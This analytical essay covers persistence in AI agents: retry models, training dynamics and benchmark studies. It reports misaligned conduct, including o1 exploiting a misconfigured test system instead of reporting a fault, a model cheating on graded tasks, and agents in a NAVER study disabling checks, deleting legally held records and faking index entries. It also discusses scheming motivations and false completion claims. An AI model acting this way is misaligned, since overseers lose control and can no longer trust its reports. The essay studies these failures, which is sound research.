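People also give up because they fear failing, looking foolish or getting hurt. Developers can produce similar caution in a model by scoring a wrong answer below an admission of failure. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an admission of failure 0, answering has the higher expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. A model trained on that score could decline to answer without having any internal state that works like fear.

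Rival desires have a closer counterpart in AI systems. Psychiatrist Scott Alexander's essay *Willpower, Human and Machine* (Astral Codex Ten) describes willpower as a contest between a planning part of the mind and older instincts. The winner depends partly on which has brought more reward in the past. Alexander suggests that AI systems could have the same weakness of will. Training might first produce quick reflexes that help with a task, and only later a planner. The planner would at first be worse than the reflexes at most things, so the system would learn to rely on the reflexes, and in some situations it might keep doing so after the planner had improved.

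Alexander gives a possible example, taken from the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in a later Astral Codex Ten essay, *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*. Anthropic's Claude models can keep writing in a clickbait style however often a user asks them to stop. A similar reflex, such as a learned habit of ending every exchange with a confident summary, would work against persistence. But the clickbait example shows only half of a struggle of will, because there is no sign of a planner trying to resist. Developers can also weaken a reflex with further training, as Reflection did with Beam's needless questions, whereas a person on a diet can't train away her hunger.

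### A model of retrying

A short calculation shows how the cost of attempts affects persistence. Suppose that each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, and that after a failure the agent tries again with probability *q*. The overall chance of success, *S*, is the chance of succeeding at once plus the chance of failing, trying again and succeeding from there:

S = p + (1 − p)qS, which gives S = p / (1 − (1 − p)q).

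The average number of attempts is 1 / (1 − (1 − p)q). If the training score gives a reward *R* for success and subtracts a cost *c* for every attempt, the expected return is

V = (pR − c) / (1 − (1 − p)q).

The table shows the results for *p* = 0.1 and *R* = 1.

| Chance of retrying (*q*) | Overall success | Average attempts | Return if *c* = 0.05 | Return if *c* = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
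| 0.5 | 18% | 1.8 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| 0.9 | 53% | 5.3 | 0.26 | −0.26 |
| 0.99 | 92% | 9.2 | 0.46 | −0.46 |

The agent in the last row is no better at any single attempt than the agent in the first, but it succeeds nine times as often. Training moves an agent toward the last row by raising *q* when pR exceeds *c*, because each attempt then gains something on average. When *c* exceeds pR, attempts lose on average, so training teaches the agent to quit.

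Skill affects persistence in this model. With a penalty of 0.15 per attempt, training discourages retrying when *p* is 0.1. If the agent improves until *p* is 0.2, it gains 0.05 per attempt on average, and the same training starts to encourage retrying.

On an impossible task, *p* is zero and the return is −c / (1 − q), so any penalty per attempt pushes the agent towards stopping. If there is no penalty, the return is zero whatever *q* is. Training on impossible tasks then doesn't teach the agent to stop, and it will persist on them as much as it has learned to elsewhere. The same problem can arise with a length penalty if developers apply it only to correct answers. A failed session then scores zero however long it was, so another attempt with some chance of success is always at least as good as giving up.

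Real training often mixes possible and impossible tasks. Suppose half the tasks have a success probability of *p* = 0.2 per attempt and half are impossible, with a reward of *R* = 1 for success and a penalty of *c* = 0.02 for each attempt. An agent that retries with a fixed probability *q* does best when *q* is about 0.89, which gives an average return of 0.22. An agent that counts its failures can do better, because each failure makes it more likely that the task is impossible. After ten failures, the chance that the task is solvable has fallen from 50% to about 10%, and the expected reward from an eleventh attempt is slightly less than the penalty. Stopping after ten failures gives an average return of 0.30. Penalising attempts can therefore favour an agent that registers its failures and judges whether another try is worthwhile, as a functional analogue of persistence would have to do.

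The starting value of *q* also matters. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) sums up the link between reinforcement learning and evolution as "Grow what is above average". *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for language models in which an attempt's probability changes in proportion to its current value, apart from some random noise. *Physics of RL* models a similar effect by making the probability of a pattern of thought an S-shaped function of an underlying number that training adjusts. If *q* works in the same way and *p* is 0.1, training pushes that number about 80 times harder at *q* = 0.5 than at *q* = 0.01. The research group Geodesic calls such effects "rich-get-richer" in *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*. A model that has picked up some habit of retrying from its pretraining text or from worked examples should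 therefore become persistent much sooner than one that almost always stops.

The timing of the score also affects how much credit a decision to continue receives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a blog post from a non-profit that studies AI risk, notes that developers of language models usually give a single score at the end of an episode. In that case every action in the episode gets the same credit, so a success on the tenth attempt reinforces all nine decisions to carry on, as well as the nine failed attempts themselves. Some other forms of reinforcement learning discount later rewards, crediting an action at time *t* with

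Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and each attempt takes one time step, a success nine attempts later counts for 39% of its value, so giving up early looks better than it would under a single final score.

The retry model treats attempts as independent, but a real agent may learn from an error message or repeat the same mistake. The model also assumes that the agent can tell when it has failed. An agent that wrongly believes its accounts balance won't try again, whatever the value of *q*.

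### Evidence from trained systems

To test the model, researchers have to compare systems before and after training, because comparing long sessions with short ones would be misleading. With *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.5, 18% of sessions that last five attempts end in success, the same as for sessions that last one, even though a higher *q* would raise the overall success rate. If the tasks also differ in difficulty, the longest sessions will tend to be on the hardest tasks, and persistence will appear to be linked to failure.

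In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published an early comparison of a model's answers over the course of training. It had trained the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning directly after pretraining. The score rewarded correct answers in a required format, not length. The model's answers still grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, while its accuracy on a competition mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The longer answers contained more checking and more changes of method. If each line of reasoning counts as an attempt, the retry model predicts this result, because an extra attempt lost the model almost nothing and some attempts succeeded.

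A longer answer doesn't always show more persistence. DeepSeek's training method, as the company first published it in 2024, spread each answer's reward or penalty across its tokens, so each token in a long wrong answer received a smaller penalty than a token in a short one. This can make failed answers longer without helping the model solve more problems.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely instead on an incident from 2024. OpenAI was testing its o1 model on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the contestant breaks into a practice computer to read a hidden string. One of the practice computers failed to start. Instead of reporting the fault, o1 found a misconfigured part of the testing system, used it to start a new copy of that computer, and got the string. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that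 OpenAI had trained o1 to solve general puzzles, not to hack. They conclude that driven behaviour "comes automatically" with skill at solving problems.

They argue more broadly that companies will get more driven AI systems as they push for the ability to solve harder problems. They allow that some simple drug discoveries might cure Alzheimer's disease, but they think curing ageing would take an AI dogged enough to develop a very deep understanding of biochemistry. They compare this with evolution, which favoured people who went after a hot meal or a sharper axe over people who lazed around looking at the water. They add that a machine could pursue a goal doggedly without feeling determined, just as the chess computer Deep Blue won without a passion for chess.

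The retry model supports a weaker version of their conclusion. Better problem solving raises *p*, which makes further attempts worthwhile, so persistence should tend to rise with skill. But "automatically" is too strong. If each attempt carries a large enough penalty, training reinforces quitting instead, and tasks that allow only one answer give no practice at retrying. The incident is a single session, so it doesn't show how often o1 gave up on other exercises or whether it would have behaved the same way before its reinforcement learning.

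OpenAI reported in July 2026 that a model designed to work for very long periods often kept trying where the company's earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. This fits the view that developers can increase persistence. But the newer model may also have been more capable, and the report doesn't separate the two effects.

### Which traits spread in training

Even when training clearly increases persistence, we can't tell from the score what inside the model produces it. According to the *behavioural selection model*, a pattern of thought becomes more common during reinforcement learning if it correlates with high reward. A Redwood Research post describes three families of motivation that could all lead to nearly the best possible score. *Fitness-seekers* aim at reward itself or something close to it, such as being the version that the company deploys. *Schemers* seek influence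 in deployment to achieve some other long-term goal. *Kludges* are patchworks of narrower motivations that together happen to produce high-scoring behaviour.

In training, an AI bookkeeper from any of these families would search the ledger a fourth time. A schemer would do it because a poor score might lead to its replacement, while a kludge might have a habit of rechecking totals that don't match. Either could behave differently from a reward-seeker once it was doing someone's real accounts with no grader involved. Redwood Research suggests that training might favour a single goal that applies everywhere, because it would be reinforced in more situations, but considers this far from certain.

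*Physics of RL* expresses the advantage of general patterns in a formula. On each training task,

expected reward = P × A + (1 − P) × B,

where *P* is the probability that the model uses the general pattern, *A* is its average reward when it does, and *B* is its average reward when it relies on skills specific to that task. The post's main example of a general pattern is reward-seeking, but its author says that much of the discussion applies to others. The pattern could be a general way of persisting, such as diagnosing each failure and trying a different approach.

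If *A* is larger than *B*, training raises *P*. It also improves the task-specific skills, so on a single task *B* may catch up with *A* before *P* has grown much. With many tasks, each success of the general pattern raises *P* on the other tasks too, while a task-specific skill helps mostly on its own task. The rarer the pattern is at the start, the more tasks it needs to become dominant. The post calls its model's assumptions strong and unrealistic, including the assumption that better task-specific skills don't make the general pattern more effective. That is doubtful for persistence, since an agent that knows more about accounting gains more from checking the ledger a fourth time. The post also leaves out penalties for length, which persistence would usually incur.

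Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. The framework predicts that, for the same total computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across tasks. A general method of persisting should be one of these strategies, since almost every long task involves some failures.

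A useful trait can still decline if it tends to occur alongside something that lowers the score. Soubki and colleagues showed this in a simplified system with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. A trait became less common if it was negatively correlated with the quality that earned reward. Persistence could decline if persistent attempts tended to run out of budget and score nothing.

### Whether trained persistence is narrow

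Developers mostly apply reinforcement learning to tasks that a program or another model can score, but much of the work in which people value determination has no such score. An agent might learn to edit code until the tests pass and still give up easily in a negotiation. Training can instill a narrower habit than it appears to. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known example in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level, and the agent learned to run to the right rather than to look for the coin.

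Some people who build training tasks for language models expect similar limits. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, Chetan Rane, a product manager at the data company Scale AI, told Kantrowitz (2026) that some generalisation happens but that "there are fundamental limitations". Scale AI helps other companies with this kind of training, so it would gain if every new skill needed its own tasks.

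An experiment at Anthropic further supports the objection. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst-designed training tasks they could find, many of which encouraged cheating. The model often cheated on graded tasks. On tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible. Nostalgebraist proposes that reflexes spread from graded tasks to ordinary use, but that goal-seeking over many steps does not. If that is right, and persistence is part of goal-seeking rather than a reflex, a model might be very persistent on a benchmark but much less so on a user's vague request.

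Alexander points out in the same essay that the abilities models learn from graded tasks do carry over to ordinary use, since companies would otherwise have no reason to train on them. Persistence depends partly on such abilities, including noticing that a method has failed, finding another, and remembering what one has already tried. These should carry over as well as other skills do. The willingness to use them when no score is expected may not carry over, and Qi's experiment didn't measure that willingness.

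Other experiments have found that training in one area changes behaviour widely. Alexander recounts a 2025 study in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, after which it also gave dangerous medical advice and suggested ways to make money by theft. In 2026 OpenAI tested whether beneficial traits could spread too, by mixing a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and openness to correction into a model's reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone also improved results outside health, and training without health or science data improved results on health. The study shows that some dispositions can spread between subjects, but it does not show that persistence does,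 because persistence was not among the traits trained.

How much training on one task affects another probably depends a great deal on how similar the two are. Puria (2026) suggests in a LessWrong note, *Puria's Shortform*, that rewarding a behaviour strengthens the motivation behind it, and that both the motivation and the skill carry over to other areas in proportion to how similar they are. Beam improved at web browsing during a stretch of training that included no browsing tasks. This could be an example, since debugging a program and searching the web both involve trying something, reading the result and trying again.

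According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, leading AI companies plan to train on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of different settings, hoping this variety will produce general skills such as making progress for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. Checkable tasks may not be enough, the essay argues, because developers also need to run each task many times from the same starting point. A thousand agents can work on identical copies of a software project, but they can't all practise the same purchase on Amazon, because the company would detect and block them. Developers can build imitations of such sites, at considerable expense, but they have no comparable way to replay a two-year effort to win over a hostile regulator. An agent's persistence in that kind of work would have to come mainly from what it had learned on shorter tasks.

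## How persistent AI agents are when tested

Suppose an AI agent has to check 100 invoices and stops after 60. It may be unable to read the next one. It may have lost its record of which invoices it has checked, or counted some twice and arrived at 100. Or it may be able to continue and know that 40 remain, but stop because training gave it a tendency to finish early. Only this last cause is a lack of persistence. A success rate can't distinguish these causes, so the most informative experiments remove one obstacle at a time and check whether the agent then finishes.

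### Collecting a fixed number of items

*Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with a benchmark called PushBench. In its main tasks, an agent searches the files of an open-source software project and submits a target number of items that fit a description. The items are fairly easy to find, so failures are less likely to be due to a lack of ability. The 36 tasks are split evenly among targets of 10, 25, 50 and 100 items. The step limit for each run rises from 30 steps for 10 items to 180 for 100.

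A separate program, the verifier, decides whether the agent has finished. If *D* is the set of distinct items submitted so far, and V(x) = 1 when item *x* is valid, the run is complete only when

|{x ∈ D : V(x) = 1}| ≥ N,

where *N* is the target. Duplicates don't count, and neither does the agent's own report. With a target of 100, an agent that has 60 valid items and announces that it has finished commits a *false completion*. One that ends the run without claiming success, or turns to the user with a question, commits *premature stopping*.

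Cai and colleagues ran three OpenAI models in two harnesses, a simple one of their own and one built on LangGraph, a framework for building agents. They compared three versions of the control software. The first let the agent stop at any time. The second kept the run going until the verifier's count reached the target. The third also tracked progress by recording the agent's submissions and searches, removed duplicates, and moved repeated searches on to the next page. The table shows the share of the 36 tasks completed.

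| Model and harness | Free to stop | Stopping blocked | Progress tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, simple | 3% | 8% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, LangGraph | 8% | 3% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1, simple | 31% | 33% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1, LangGraph | 31% | 39% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4, simple | 31% | 47% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4, LangGraph | 17% | 22% | 78% |

Across all six rows, preventing agents from stopping early raised success only from 20% to 25%, while tracking progress raised it to 73%. This suggests that readiness to quit was not the main fault. GPT-4.1 mini in LangGraph never stopped early, and it used up its steps in 92% of runs. It had no usable record of what it had already tried, and about nine in ten of its submissions repeated earlier ones.

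GPT-5.4 stopped early in 58% of runs in the same harness. When the software blocked those stops, the share of duplicate submissions rose and few extra runs succeeded. Two general-purpose memory systems, which kept a record of earlier actions but did not block stopping, each brought GPT-5.4's success rate to 72%. All of the remaining failures were premature stops. Poor record-keeping therefore accounts for most of this model's failures, but it still sometimes quits early when the record is good.

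The tracking software also did some of the agent's work. In a follow-up with GPT-4.1, removing duplicates and remembering searched pages together brought the result to 44%. The rest of the rise to 72% came from a component that turned candidates the agent had already seen into submissions. Some of the improvement therefore doesn't show why the unaided agent failed.

Cai and colleagues also tested two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code with the Sonnet 4.6 model and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4. Each completed seven of nine tasks at 50 items but three of nine at 100. Prompting the agents to keep a checklist of accepted items, duplicates and the number remaining did not change either result. Nine tasks is a small sample, and both companies have released newer models since.

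The scores of 69–78% are averages over all four targets, so they do not show that tracking would solve the problem at 100 items. The best result, 78%, is 28 tasks out of 36, which an agent could reach by completing every task up to 50 items and only one of the nine at 100.

In a second set of tasks, agents had to complete 3 to 20 items, each a small check or edit. No agent completed a single task when it was free to stop or when the software only blocked it from stopping, and tracking raised the success rate to between 25% and 50%. The zeros are weaker evidence about persistence than they seem, because without tracking GPT-5.4 submitted no valid items at all, and in LangGraph it used up its steps every time. This is a different problem from giving up after 60 of 100 items.

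### When agents abandon a goal

PushBench rewards an agent for continuing until it reaches the target. Sometimes dropping a goal is the better choice, and people are often slow to do so. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) gave language models a game other researchers had designed to measure this bias in people.

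The player earns a point for each fishing net filled with one kind of animal: crab, octopus or fish. Every turn offers a different amount of each. Taking the same animal again adds to the net, while switching to another loses the progress. Because the amounts gradually change and sometimes jump, a player with a half-full net of crabs may do better by starting again with fish.

The researchers used a model that looks several turns ahead to calculate how much a player would gain by abandoning the current animal. The *indifference point* is the gain at which the player is equally likely to stay or switch. An ideal player has an indifference point of 0 and switches as soon as switching is the better choice. A player with a positive value stays too long, and one with a negative value leaves too soon.

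| Player | Average indifference point | Average nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | too few switches to calculate | fewer than humans |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B had biases close to the human one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched animals in only 10 of its 40 games, and only once in each of those, so its indifference point is theoretically infinite. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments to predict human choices, switched too readily.

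A model can score the same as people for a different reason. When Qwen3 32B switched, it picked the best alternative less often than people did, so its bias may come from playing poorly in general. Gemini 2.5 Pro played well, but the human data were public and could have been in its training text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 might have been committed to its first choice or failed to register that another offer was better.

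GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still persisted longer than people did, which counts against the idea that AI systems as a class lack persistence. Repeated runs of one model also varied much less than people did, so if a company deploys many copies of a stubborn model, nearly all of them will be stubborn. The standard deviation of the indifference point was 1.63 for humans and between 0.53 and 0.88 for the four models that had one.

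### Recovering from a broken tool

*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents persist when something outside their control goes wrong. The agent answers 830 questions about databases by calling functions from a library of 4,450. Every question has at least two separate solutions. When the agent tries one, the benchmark disables the function and returns an error, but leaves another solution open. The researchers also ran questions without the fault to measure how much the setback reduced accuracy.

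GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the Llama and Qwen 2.5 models in the study all did worse when the first function failed, including the larger models, which were more accurate overall. Agents also found it harder to form a backup plan when the list contained more irrelevant functions. This suggests that some of them failed because they couldn't find a working alternative, however persistent they were.

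All these models had come out by early 2025, and later ones seem to recover better. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from the non-profit METR, had already found that newer agents adapted to mistakes where an older version of GPT-4 tended to repeat the failed action. OpenAI's July 2026 report of a model that kept trying where its predecessors had stopped also suggests improvement. Neither used the *Hell or High Water* questions, so they don't show how much the gap on them has narrowed.

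### Success on longer tasks

METR measures AI capabilities, and its best-known measure is the *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the length of a task as the time a human expert needs for it. METR fits a curve to an agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths, mostly in software, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve falls to 50%. METR would not count a PushBench task as long. It treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many workers could share them.

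A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not its endurance. An agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't usually work for two hours, because agents finish most tasks they complete several times faster than people do. The horizon is still relevant to persistence because longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong, and the success rate of an agent that repairs its mistakes should fall less as tasks get longer.

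Horizons have grown quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet led in early 2025 with 59 minutes. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, was 5 to 66 hours, according to Understanding AI. The interval is so wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection. METR (2026) had raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it still calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable. Later that year, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models continued to improve on work that a program can check, but when they designed evaluations, METR staff judged none of them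 useful. The models could have failed at this because of poor judgement rather than a lack of persistence.

The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple account of why success falls with length. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains, and one failure ruins the task. If *T* is the length at which it succeeds half the time, then its success on a task of length *t* is

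S(t) = 2^(−t/T).

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with *T* as the half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. It reaches 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about 52 seconds or less. Ord took the formula's rough fit to METR's data as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

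The fit was imperfect from the start. The formula predicts that the task length for 80% success is about a third of the length for 50%, but METR's original paper found it to be between a quarter and a sixth. People did better on long tasks than the formula predicts, succeeding on about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours. Ord gives 6.25% as the constant-risk prediction for 12 hours, but his formula gives 2⁻⁸, or 0.4%, so people exceeded the prediction by even more than he suggests.

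In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a curve that lets the risk of failure change during a task. With *T* again as the 50% horizon, the curve is

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k).

When *k* is 1, this is Ord's half-life model. When *k* is below 1, the risk per minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated *k* at about 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that his constant-risk hypothesis was probably wrong and put the typical *k* for AI agents at about 0.6. The table shows what these values imply for an agent and a human with the same 50% horizon.

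| Task length | Constant risk (*k* = 1) | AI agents (*k* = 0.6) | Humans (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-eighth of the horizon | 92% | 82% | 73% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Eight times the horizon | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

The last human figure matches METR's result at 12 hours, or eight times 1.5 hours. Hamilton suggests that people correct their errors better than AI agents do. He warns that his data were limited, and METR's curve fits about as well as his.

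### Whether the risk really falls during a task

A falling risk might mean that an agent settles into a task and learns from its early failures, as a persistent person would, or it might only reflect a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Such a mixture produces the same curve even when the risk stays constant within each task. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of eight hours. Lengthening the tasks from zero to one hour removes 29% of the successes. Lengthening them from eight hours to nine removes only about 9% of the remaining successes, because nearly all of those are on the easier tasks.

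In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that measuring the curve more precisely can't solve this problem. Both METR's curve and Hamilton's are compatible with a risk that rises during each task. Repeated runs are more informative. If the risk is constant, two runs of a one-hour task involve as much total risk as one run of a two-hour task of the same kind, so both short runs should succeed as often as the single long one. If they both succeed more often than that, the risk appears to rise with length.

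Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model. The risk appeared to rise for the five strongest models in METR's older data release. Results from the newer release were mixed, and the effect disappeared for all ten of its strongest models when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing. The test also assumes that long tasks contain the same mix of easy and hard cases as short ones.

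Even a rising risk would have more than one possible explanation. Early mistakes might compound, or a task that takes people twice as long might be more than twice as hard for an AI. The second is plausible because the time a task takes people is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI systems, but that difficulty rose steadily for tasks longer than 30 minutes.

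The human curve has a similar weakness, since it combines people of different ability. In METR's data, people's success rate falls more slowly than AI agents' as tasks get longer, but the data don't show that greater persistence is the reason. Researchers could test this directly by giving agents the same task at several lengths and inserting errors to see which ones they repair.

### Substitutes for persistence

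If a model gives up easily, a harness can partly compensate by telling it to continue whenever it tries to stop. PushBench's blocked-stopping version does much the same, and its gain of five percentage points suggests that the instruction helps little unless the harness also tells the agent what remains to be done. The instruction can also do harm, for instance when the task is impossible.

Another substitute is to start again from the beginning many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

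1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 30 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. A company can run all 30 at once on separate computers, whereas a person trying one attempt after another might have to stay determined through as many as 29 failures.

Someone or something has to recognise the successful attempt. For software, a set of tests may do this. If nobody can tell correct answers from wrong ones, choosing among the 30 at random is right only 10% of the time. If a check accepts every correct answer but also 5% of wrong ones, 69% of the answers it accepts are correct, since 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.69.

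The 96% figure also assumes that the agent has the same 10% chance of solving every task. If an agent instead had a 50% chance on one-fifth of tasks and no chance on the rest, its average success rate would still be 10%, but 30 attempts at each task would solve only 20% of them. Real agents fall between these two cases. METR reports that on tasks near GPT-5's time horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao cites a finding that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

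Some tasks that look hopeless may still be worth more attempts. METR normally runs each task six times, and an agent with a 10% chance of success on each run would fail all six runs 53% of the time.

Repeated attempts also cost money, and stopping those likely to fail early would leave money for more attempts. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) could often predict failure from a small model's internal activity after its first action, when its visible behaviour gave almost no clue. They tested three models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on a crafting game and a simulated shop. Stopping the runs that looked likely to fail cut the text the models generated by 25% to 60%, at a setting meant to keep 90% of the runs that would have succeeded.

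If the largest saving carried over to a task with *p* = 0.1, the budget for 10 full attempts would cover about 25 attempts with early stopping. Each would have a 9% chance of success, because stopping early loses a tenth of the successes. The chance of at least one success would rise from 65% to 91%.

The models in this study carried information about their likely failure but kept going anyway. A model with a functional analogue of persistence would have to use such information in deciding whether to continue. Ruan and colleagues used a separate program to read this information and stop the run, so their results don't show whether the models used it themselves.

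## When more persistence makes results worse

AISafety.info's article says that the processes that optimise an AI system's intelligence can also optimise any other trait that matters. One reader commented that this was mathematically impossible, because if a trait matters, so does its opposite, and increasing one decreases the other. For example, a bookkeeper can't become both more inclined to keep looking for a missing 412 dollars and more inclined to write it off.

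### Traits and their opposites

The objection is valid for the word "increase", which the reader quoted. Another commenter asked whether "optimize", the word now in the article, would fix the problem. It fixes the mathematical part. A cook who optimises the salt in a soup doesn't add as much as possible, and a process that optimises courage will stop short of rashness if rashness lowers the score.

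The reader also argued on economic grounds that the best amount of courage is low. Investors want assets that reliably make money, so they bid up the price until the profit is small relative to it. A brave owner sometimes takes risks that lose money, which makes a business less reliable, so the market selects for less courage. A commenter replied that this assumes people already have the most profitable mix of traits, even though some people are more diligent and intelligent than others and do succeed. Even if the reader is right about the market, the argument is about which traits AI systems will have, not how powerful they can become. If timidity is more profitable, training for profit will produce timid systems that make a lot of money.

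The other reply is that courage and caution aren't two ends of a single scale. A commenter accepted that no machine could have the maximum of both, but thought one could still improve on people in both. Economists call such a change a *Pareto improvement*, one that makes things better by at least one measure and worse by none.

The retry model shows how this could work for persistence. In the earlier mixture of tasks, half have a 20% chance of being solved on each attempt and half are impossible. A good agent completes many of the solvable tasks and wastes few attempts on the impossible ones.

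| Agent's rule | Solvable tasks completed | Attempts wasted on each impossible task |
|---|---|---|
| Retry with probability 0.89 | 69% | 9.1 |
| Retry with probability 0.95 | 83% | 20 |
| Stop after nine failures | 87% | 9 |
| Never stop, except on a task it recognises as impossible after one failure | 100% | 1 |

The agent in the second row is more persistent than the first, so it completes more tasks but wastes more attempts, which is the trade-off the reader described. The agent in the third row does better than the first on both measures. It counts its failures, whereas the first quits at random, sometimes after one failure and sometimes after thirty. The agent in the last row never gives up on one kind of task and always gives up on the other, so it has no fixed level of persistence. It does well because it can tell the two kinds apart.

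### Tasks with no permitted solution

Wasted attempts are a mild cost. An agent that keeps trying may also find a way to finish that it isn't allowed to use. Suppose that a task has no permitted solution, but that each attempt has a 2% chance of reaching the goal by a forbidden route. If the agent retries with probability *q*, the chance that it eventually breaks the rule is

B = 0.02 / (1 − 0.98q).

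| Chance of retrying (*q*) | Success on an ordinary task (10% per attempt) | Rule-breaking on a task with no permitted solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 53% | 17% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 67% |

An agent that looks harmless when its persistence, *q*, is 0.5 breaks the rule in two out of three runs when *q* is 0.99, even though each attempt is no riskier. Raising *q* from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies ordinary success by 1.7 and rule-breaking by 4. Tests on short tasks, where agents make only a few attempts, could easily miss this problem.

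Persistence is most likely to lead to rule-breaking when no permitted solution exists. If each attempt has a 10% chance of finding a permitted solution and a 2% chance of finding a forbidden one, the agent breaks the rules in at most one run in six, however persistent it is, because it usually finds the permitted solution first. If only the forbidden solution exists, the share of runs that break the rules approaches 100% as *q* approaches 1.

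Training could make either number worse. A grader that checks only whether the agent reached the goal rewards the forbidden route, which reinforces both the retrying and the forbidden step. A grader that detects the violation and penalises it has the opposite effect. The developer can also try to lower the 2% without changing *q*. An agent that recognises the forbidden route and rules it out can try a thousand times without breaking any rule, but those attempts will still be wasted.

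### Adding persistence by prompt

Researchers at the AI laboratory of NAVER, a South Korean internet company, tested how persistence affects rule-breaking in real agents. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, gave four models three office tasks that they could not complete within the rules:

- Bring a store of records below its size limit. After the agent deletes everything it may delete, the store is still too large, and the remaining records are under a legal hold.
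- Release a new version of some software. The release needs an approval that the responsible manager has not given.
- Send a customer list to a business partner. The list that the partner wants includes customers whose data the privacy policy does not allow the company to share.

The agent could always stop, report the problem and leave everything intact. In the baseline runs it worked alone. In the comparison runs the researchers added an instruction to see the task through and not leave it unfinished, and whenever the agent tried to stop before reaching the goal, the harness prompted it to reread the request and keep going, up to six times. A program then checked the final state of the files for violations.

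Across the four models, the added persistence doubled the number of runs with violations, from 56 of 192 (29.2%) to 112 of 192 (58.3%). Some agents switched off the check that should have stopped them, and others raised the storage limit. One deleted the protected records and filled the index with invented entries to make the records look intact.

The researchers also ran the persistent agents with simulated users, who sent a message each time the agent finished a step of its plan or tried to stop. The table gives the share of runs with a violation for two of these users. One expressed trust and told the agent to carry on, and the other asked whether the agent was confident in what it had just done, and why.

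| Model | Alone | Alone, persistence added | Persistence added, trusting user | Persistence added, questioning user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 48% | 79% | 77% | 52% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 33% | 73% | 50% | 33% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35% | 54% | 69% | 40% |
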